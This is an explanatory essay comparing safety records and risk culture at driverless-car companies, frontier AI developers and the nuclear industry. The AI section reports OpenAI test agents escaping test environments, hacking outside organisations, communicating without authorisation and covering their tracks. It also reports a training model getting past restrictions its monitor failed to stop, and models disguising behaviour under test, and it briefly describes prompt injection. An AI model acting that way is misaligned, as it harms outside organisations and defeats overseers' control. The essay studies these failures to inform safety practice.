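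The human drivers in these figures also include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober professional in a new car would be a harder standard, but nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate it. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo makes part of this comparison. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars also drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, so there are fewer people to injure, although this should not affect the airbag figures.

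The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied, but its result makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of method explains the whole advantage.

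Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Cumulative rates like those in the table would be slow to show a decline in safety. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, its overall advantage would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. The published figure was also 82 per cent about 100 million miles earlier, so a doubling is unlikely, but a smaller increase would hardly show.

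### The 275-million-mile test

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The 3/*n* rule, applied to miles instead of flights, gives a distance of about 3 divided by the death rate per mile. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars entered public use.

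Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it passed 275 million in July 2026 and reached roughly 350 million by the end of November. It accumulated these miles largely by running a public service, so regulators had to decide whether to allow such a service years before they had this evidence.

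However, people have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a group of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and a person in another car died. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). In both cases another vehicle started the crash, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death on the record and about 578 million with two, and Waymo has driven less than either.

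Counting both deaths in full is too harsh on Waymo. The national rate spreads a death in a two-car crash over the miles of both cars, so a fleet of average drivers would be involved in fatal crashes more often per mile than that rate suggests. On the other hand, the national rate includes fast rural roads, where Waymo hardly drives. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in its cities. Measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles by RAND's calculation, or about 44 years at the present pace. For now, the figures on serious injuries are much better evidence than those on deaths.

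### School buses, floods and roadworks

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after one such case. Since the fleet was covering two million miles a week, the regulator thought it very likely there had been others. Austin's school district had recorded 19 cases by early December, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

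The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving. The district told Reuters that the company refused, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December, after updating their software. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

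Two more incidents in Austin in January 2026 became part of an NTSB investigation. Later that month a Waymo hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry. In November NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the new software was on every car. The review covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that this is nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns, and that Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

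Waymo responded differently to two other faults, by restricting when or where its cars drove. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy. After it emerged that the cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

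The constraint view predicts that an organisation that is becoming safer will accept a limit on performance before anyone has found a fix. With the school buses, Waymo kept driving and relied on a software update, and the district had to document that the update had failed. Waymo could reasonably argue that keeping its cars away from schools would put more human drivers there, who injure people more often per mile, but it accepted limits in floods and roadworks without proof of an injury. None of the school-bus cases in its recall filing involved a collision, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the crash statistics could not have revealed the problem.

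### Tesla's onboard monitors

Tesla began charging invited customers for rides in Austin in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In the San Francisco area, where Tesla lacked the permits for a driverless service, employees sat behind the wheel. In January 2026 the company began offering some rides in Austin with no employee on board.

Waymo also used safety drivers before it moved to driverless service, so they can be a sensible stage in development. The Tempe crash shows that the protection they provide depends on whether they are paying attention and whether anyone checks that they are. Safety drivers also make the crash record harder to interpret, because a trip on which one prevents a collision is counted as safe, although the car might have crashed without them.

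Outsiders cannot calculate a reliable crash rate for Tesla's service, so they cannot tell whether its cars are more dangerous than Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report crashes, but not the miles they drive or whether a human driver was in the car for those miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies do not.

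### What separates the companies

Permits alone do not explain the differences between companies. Uber and Waymo tested in Arizona at the same time under the same light rules, and Cruise and Waymo both held California's driverless permits in 2023. Companies also choose where to operate. Uber left California rather than accept its permit system, and Tesla began in Texas, which then required no state permit. A company that avoids strict rules may already be less cautious, so a poor record in a permissive state could reflect the company or the state's rules. California's system made it easier to intervene because the DMV could suspend permits. But the DMV suspended Cruise's only after learning that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, so a staged permit system depends on honest reporting.

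Pace looks more important. Waymo spent more than a decade on development before the public could ride without a driver, whereas Uber reduced its crews to get more cars on the road, and Cruise was spreading to new cities while San Francisco's officials were asking it to slow down. Alphabet could afford to wait, but GM eventually decided that it could not justify the cost. Waymo is now expanding quickly too. Claims Journal links to reports that it plans to increase its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, which would test whether its caution depended on growing slowly.

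This comparison covers only five companies, including Amazon's Zoox, which began giving public rides in Las Vegas in 2025. They differ in pace, technology, funding and openness, so many explanations could fit the differences in their records. Luck also matters, since a hit-and-run driver might have thrown the San Francisco pedestrian in front of a Waymo instead, though Waymo's car might not have pulled over and its staff might have told regulators more. The cases can show that a practice is dangerous, such as leaving one unsupervised person to watch a machine that rarely fails, but not how much of Waymo's better record comes from its culture.

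Crash rates measure outcomes, so Waymo's could reflect careful managers, excellent sensors or both. Investigators have described how Uber's programme and Cruise worked internally, but only after each had failed, and no comparable account of Waymo or Tesla exists. The NTSB's investigation in Austin may provide the first for Waymo, if it examines not only the software but also who decided to keep the cars running near schools.

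## AI developers: company documents and insider accounts

Waymo publishes detailed crash figures but little about how its managers make decisions. By contrast, many former employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have described their employers' attitudes to risk, but there is no public count of serious failures per million uses, or even agreement on what counts as a serious failure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the fullest record because so many of its former staff have spoken out.

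### From research laboratory to mass service

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before lapsing into gibberish, and withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Critics, many of them academics, thought the danger exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. This approach resembled flight testing, in which testers increase exposure a step at a time and look for trouble before the next step.

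OpenAI released ChatGPT directly to the general public in November 2022 as a "research preview". People soon came to rely on it for work and study, and more than a billion people now use AI services. OpenAI had thus given an experimental label to what quickly became a routine service, the reverse of NASA's decision to call an experimental vehicle "operational". OpenAI used the label to warn users that the chatbot might be wrong, but could not tell them much about how it might fail, because it was releasing the chatbot partly to find that out.

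The staff changed too. When David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, he wrote that he was one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He must have joined some months after ChatGPT appeared, and few of his colleagues can have worked at OpenAI when it was a laboratory without a mass product. So many newcomers need not make an organisation careless. Aircraft carrier crews turned over about as fast, and Rochlin and colleagues thought this kept them alert, but the Navy had long-established procedures to teach its recruits.

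Steven Adler, a safety researcher whose resignation Fortune (2025) covered, told Wired late that year that staff had needed to be told OpenAI was "also a research lab". In 2019 this would have been obvious to everyone there. His recollection is evidence of how employees saw the company, but not of which risks they would accept.

Jan Leike made a more specific complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had jointly led Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare). OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never kept this promise. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and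 his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

The dispute over computing power is the most useful part of Leike's account because someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it. His claim about safety culture is much harder to check, and a researcher whose project lost a budget dispute might well see the result as a decline in culture. Even so, a company that gives a safety team less than it promised while expanding its products has changed its priorities, whatever its managers believe about safety.

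### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety, in which it reinterpreted the GPT-2 release. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that assumption, the only way to prepare was to treat each existing model with more caution than its abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI now expected continuous progress, so it favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public and correcting faults found in use.

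Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, helped decide how to release GPT-2. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that he resigned in 2024, when the company also disbanded his AGI readiness team. Brundage objected that the GPT-2 release had itself been iterative, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He denied that anyone had based the decision on a sudden leap to AGI, and said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

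Brundage's main concern was the burden of proof. He thought the new account treated worries as alarmist, and that the company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, when they had to prove that flying was unsafe. But Brundage was inferring an attitude from one passage in a company post, and he was defending his own past work. The company's post does not show that anyone at OpenAI applied such a standard to a particular launch.

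The two sides agree on most of what happened in 2019 but disagree about what it proves. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The model may have been harmless, making the caution unnecessary, or the staged release may have given others time to prepare. One uneventful release cannot show which explanation is right. The interpretation still matters, because new employees who are told that GPT-2 was a false alarm will probably be slower to raise concerns about later models.

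### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI argues that a developer learns from the way people use each model and can improve its safeguards before releasing the next. This argument has force because wide use exposes rare failures that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in ten million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations before release has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A service that handles a billion conversations a day will produce about a hundred such answers daily, which its developer can study and correct.

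Users also do things that testers do not think of. If a company kept its models secret for several years, the public would eventually face a much larger jump in capability, with safeguards that few outsiders had tried to defeat. Schools, employers and governments would have had less practice in adapting. If powerful AI is coming anyway, releasing it in small steps seems better.

By the same arithmetic, though, about a hundred people a day would receive the dangerous answer until the developer noticed and fixed it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that gradual release may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

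Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative objected more narrowly that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. An airline can learn a good deal from the next thousand flights after changing one component, but most of its earlier experience no longer applies if it replaces the whole aircraft.

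Trager also noticed that the 2025 post did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group uses a model before everyone else. Staging would keep much of the benefit of learning from use, though the developer would give up some time and revenue. If 1 per cent of users had access to the imaginary service, the dangerous answer would still appear about once a day, but far fewer people would receive it. The case for learning from use is therefore stronger than the case for releasing a model to everyone on the first day.

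### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026 the most serious known failures came from models that companies were still testing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both disclosed that AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own for a long time, had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. One of the targets was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use.

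OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it was reviewing 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis. It thought their traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May.

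Regulators' limits on experimental aircraft protect outsiders. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had no such protection and did not know that a test was taking place, like Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe. OpenAI could have postponed every product launch that year and still had these incidents, so a safety policy that applies only at release comes too late for this kind of risk.

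It is hard to judge from the disclosures whether caution was eroding. As with near misses, more reports may mean only that companies have begun to look harder. Staff may also have come to regard small violations as ordinary, which would be normalization of deviance. To establish that, investigators would need records from before the serious incidents showing when employees first saw an agent exceed its permissions and what they did about it.

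### Robinson's essay

Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the safety team's work on transparency and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, according to the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

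Robinson's central claim is that OpenAI has prospered by trial and error, a method that "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a model in training again got past its restrictions, even though OpenAI had tightened its controls. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as intended. Robinson also noted that Anthropic had switched off some of its own protections through a configuration error, and he did not present OpenAI as uniquely careless.

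He thought new rules and laws would not be enough, because the fault lay in the culture. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme self-confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility. He described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He conceded that he could have stayed to fight for changes, but said he and his colleagues had seldom had time even to consider large ones.

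Robinson wanted AI developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake could not lead to disaster. In his years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI could check from its personnel files whether it lacked such people, though that would not settle whether nuclear practice would suit AI.

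He also asked for a new science of alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, before anyone builds much stronger models. Researchers can't yet fully define alignment and can measure it only coarsely, and a model may detect that it is being tested and disguise its behaviour. If so, a clean test record is weaker evidence than a clean flight record, because aircraft don't perform differently when inspected.

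Robinson ended the essay with a moral objection. He wrote that some enthusiasts imagine a good future in which machines regard a city such as New York or Chicago much as people regard an anthill, and that he did not want his children to live in it. He argued that organisations must remember how to treat people well before they can teach a superintelligence to do so.

Robinson's argument about failures depends on how fast safeguards reduce the number of serious failures and how fast each failure becomes more harmful. Suppose each generation of models has half as many serious failures as the one before, but each failure does three times the damage. Total harm then rises by half with every generation and is more than seven times as great after five. If the damage per failure only doubled, total harm would stay the same. Trial and error therefore need not become more dangerous as capability grows,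 and nobody has measured either rate.

The calculation no longer holds if one failure could be irreversible. Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had warned of a real risk of a catastrophic, permanent loss of control in the near future. Robinson reasoned that if Christiano was right, trial and error should end, because there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older industries improved by studying their accidents, but an irreversible accident would remove the feedback that such learning needs. Someone who thinks such a loss of control very unlikely can accept most of Robinson's facts and still prefer iterative deployment.

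OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. He said it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. He added that it was strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. These measures respond to the incidents Robinson mentioned. The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not address his complaints about pace or the lack of staff from other dangerous industries.

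### Caution and erosion in 2026

Some recent decisions supported OpenAI's claim to be cautious. It had paused part of the training of its most advanced models, and in the week of Robinson's essay it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Cancelling a finished product costs money and gives competitors an opening, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise. It is also what the constraint view predicts.

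But the cancellation came after months of embarrassing disclosures, in the same week that AI executives signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump. Like NASA's caution after the loss of *Challenger*, the interruption at OpenAI did not last. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the faults in those weeks, or it may have become willing to accept more risk. Only comparing the two models' test results and the arguments for releasing each would show which.

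Anthropic's decisions are harder to classify, because its written promises became weaker while at least some of its behaviour became more cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stopping the training of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and gave up that unconditional promise, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. This looks like erosion, since a company most needs a firm limit when competition makes the limit hard to keep. Anthropic could answer that a promise it no longer expected to keep would only mislead people.

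Nine months later Anthropic did delay training. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start the main training of its next model in January, at least six weeks late, so that it could first improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but continued smaller-scale research.

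Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which suggests that the delay alone will do little for public safety. It is still some evidence about risk culture, because Anthropic stopped without an accident, and NASA rarely did so under schedule pressure. However, the delay was voluntary, and Anthropic is free to reverse it.

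How a company treats dissenters is another sign of its risk culture. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues, as Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

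OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had explained too little, because the kind of information involved determined whether such a drastic step was justified. Without knowing what kind it was, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished dissent or enforced a reasonable rule. If colleagues believe the researchers' version, the effect on them may be the same in either case.

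OpenAI has also reorganised its safety work. When its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, the research chief Mark Chen told WIRED that safety needed to be integrated with model development and influence launches earlier. This is sensible, because engineers can correct a design more easily at the start than just before release. But safety staff who report to the people building the model may find it harder to stop them. The change could be a sign of caution or of a weakening safety culture, depending on whether anyone outside the development team can still block a launch.

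### What the safety policies commit companies to

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

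The table gives the median company's score in each area. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

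Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. The scores measure what the frameworks contain, not how employees behave. A company that had never written about its culture would score badly even if it was careful, and adding a few paragraphs could raise a careless company's score. OceanGate, for example, would probably have earned some credit for its frequent safety meetings.

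Other scores are more informative because they concern matters that a policy ought to settle. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the level of risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several companies judged their risks partly by comparison with competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

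Some vagueness is reasonable in a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Airlines can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but AI developers have no such record for risks that have not yet appeared. The law may add to this vagueness, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

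The low scores also depend on the criteria used. These follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the raters, and people who preferred another approach might have weighted them differently. The gap between the median and the best existing practice is harder to dismiss because, whatever the right standard is, the typical company had not adopted commitments that at least one competitor was already willing to make.

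### Former employees as witnesses

People who resign over safety are not a random sample of a company's staff. Satisfied colleagues have little reason to write an essay, and those who have doubts but stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs or their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Fortune (2024) names eight of them in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Without the departure rate in other teams, his estimate does not show how many left because of safety.

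Their reasons also varied, so counting every departure as a protest would exaggerate the number of protests. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. According to Tech Brew (2026), Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week because it was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's team preparing for catastrophic risks, gave up that role but stayed at the company. Obsolete reports that he described himself as an intern returning to building things.

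Some commenters on Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigned on grounds of conscience to disclose their shareholdings, and suspected that people discover their principles after becoming rich. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that he alone decided to speak. His defenders replied that people without savings can seldom afford to criticise an employer, and that a critic's financial security does not make the criticism false. Former employees who still own shares may lose money if they damage the company's reputation.

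Leike, Brundage and Robinson worked on different things and left over a period of more than two years, yet all three said that pressure to release products overrode caution. Their agreement deserves some weight, but their accounts are not fully independent, because each could read what people who left earlier had said. Robinson wrote that he shared other former employees' view that companies were not careful enough. His account is most persuasive where it gives details that others could check, such as the monitoring system that raised an alarm but did not stop the model.

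Better evidence exists for Boeing, where investigators with legal powers obtained internal documents and a staff survey from before the crashes. No comparable official study of an AI developer's culture appears to have been published, and no developer seems to have released a full staff survey on whether employees feel free to stop a launch. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. Investigators could check the insiders' accounts against the companies' records if they ask who knew about earlier warnings and who had the authority to stop the tests.

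## Do the lessons of aviation and nuclear power apply to AI development?

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he urged AI developers to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports. His advice assumes that the habits that made those industries safer will also work for a technology that fails differently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. Civil nuclear power is a closer comparison for risk culture, because electricity companies took over a military technology and had to make it safe enough for the public.

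### The case for transfer

Schedule pressure, misplaced faith in a good record and failure to report bad news to senior managers occur in organisations with no technology in common. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from reactors, aircraft, submarines and banks. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff postponed a safety test into the night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quarterly quotas, and the late shift did not recognise that the reactor had become dangerous. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

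Such failures also happen in banks, which have no rubber seals or insulating foam, so the causes must lie at least partly in how people organise their work. Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies, citing talk of an "AI race", safety reviewers with no power of veto, and managers who treat good benchmark scores as proof that a product is safe. The cases they draw on, like Rasmussen's, are all failures, but an AI company would still need a reason other than its new technology to think itself immune.

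In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a more specific charge, that AI vendors are normalizing deviance. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system that reads the text follows them. Rehberger argued that vendors knew a model's output was unreliable but were building products that relied on it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a note on Rehberger's essay, the programmer Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care before such an attack did serious economic harm.

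Like NASA's engineers, AI vendors could be treating a lack of serious harm as evidence of safety. Their evidence is weaker than NASA's, because attackers may be waiting until a target is worth the trouble. But it is hard to confirm that vendors' cultures work this way, because outsiders have to infer their attitudes from their products, whereas Vaughan read NASA's internal reviews and could trace how the engineers' standards changed. Some vendors may have accepted the risk deliberately and limited what their systems can do.

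Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as a tool. They borrow a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, writing that engineers often discuss culture as if it were an operating system a company could install. A good culture allows a junior employee to object, but the objection will stop a launch only if managers have decided in advance to accept the consequences of stopping. Appointing official critics achieves little by itself. In experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when their colleagues regarded the dissent as a formality.

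The software industry already has one commitment of this kind. Engineers who keep large websites running agree an "error budget" with managers, which is the amount of downtime the company will tolerate. If the company promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up that time, the engineers can hold back new features without proving that the next one is dangerous. Managers can overrule them, but must then explain the decision in a formal review. Error budgets work largely because outages, unlike many harms that worry AI safety researchers, are easy to measure and cost the company money.

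### From submarines to power stations

American nuclear power grew out of the Navy's submarine programme, which Hyman Rickover ran from 1949 to 1982. His engineers built and ran a prototype reactor in the Idaho desert before the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955. Rickover interviewed officers for the programme himself, and his office remained responsible for the reactors after they entered service. The developers therefore never handed the reactors over to operators they did not know, which is what usually happens when a technology enters public service.

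In 1953 the government cancelled a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier, and Rickover's team turned the design into a civil power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station began supplying electricity in December 1957. A local company, Duquesne Light, ran the plant, but Rickover's office supervised the training of its operators and kept representatives on site.

Later plants used the same general type of reactor without the Navy's supervision. Electricity companies whose experience was mainly with coal bought reactors from competing manufacturers, which made them much bigger within a few years. Shippingport produced about 60 megawatts, while the second reactor at Three Mile Island could produce about 900.

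The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but it has lost two nuclear submarines. After *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme to certify that hulls would keep water out. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer, points out that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine. *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had no certificate because of schedule pressure. Kroll and colleagues count *Scorpion* as a vessel the programme covered, but agree that the Navy had cut short its overhaul to get it back to sea.

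### Three Mile Island

A large reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months when its cooling failed on 28 March 1979. A pump stopped, the reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve stuck open, but a control-room light made it appear closed. The operators, all Navy veterans, had learned never to let the pressuriser, a part of the cooling system, fill with water. Their instruments indicated that it was filling, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

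In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there made the same mistake but noticed it in time. One of the manufacturer's engineers urged the company to alert its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still had some of the promotional attitude of the agency it had split from. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight inquiries and added that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important.

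Witnesses before the Kemeny Commission kept using the word "mindset". The commission wrote that after years in which no plant had hurt a member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Engineers had studied the bursting of a huge pipe in great detail and assumed that lesser faults needed no special attention. They had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people running it. The rules had become so complicated that companies mistook compliance for safety. AI developers who test mainly for spectacular misuse could make a similar mistake by overlooking lesser faults. In one of the incidents at OpenAI that Robinson described, for example, a monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model.

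### How nuclear companies came to inspect one another

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, first led by Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. Civil plants had used the Navy's reactor design since 1957, but they adopted its way of supervising operators only after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had employed naval veterans for years by then, so hiring people from a careful organisation had not been enough.

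INPO's inspectors visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and tell its managers what to improve. The institute has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from member companies (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

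James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told an official inquiry in 2010 that a typical American plant in the early 1980s had about seven automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output. By 2010 the typical plant had none and produced more than 91 per cent. Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis that credited INPO with part of this improvement. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed.

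The accident record is limited evidence that American civil reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. They had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident and have run for about 4,500 since, without another as serious. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed constant, a single accident in those 5,000 reactor-years would have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling within the first 500. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence because there were hundreds of them.

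Joseph Rees called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies all feared another accident, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. INPO relied mainly on peer pressure, showing executives how their plants compared with everyone else's.

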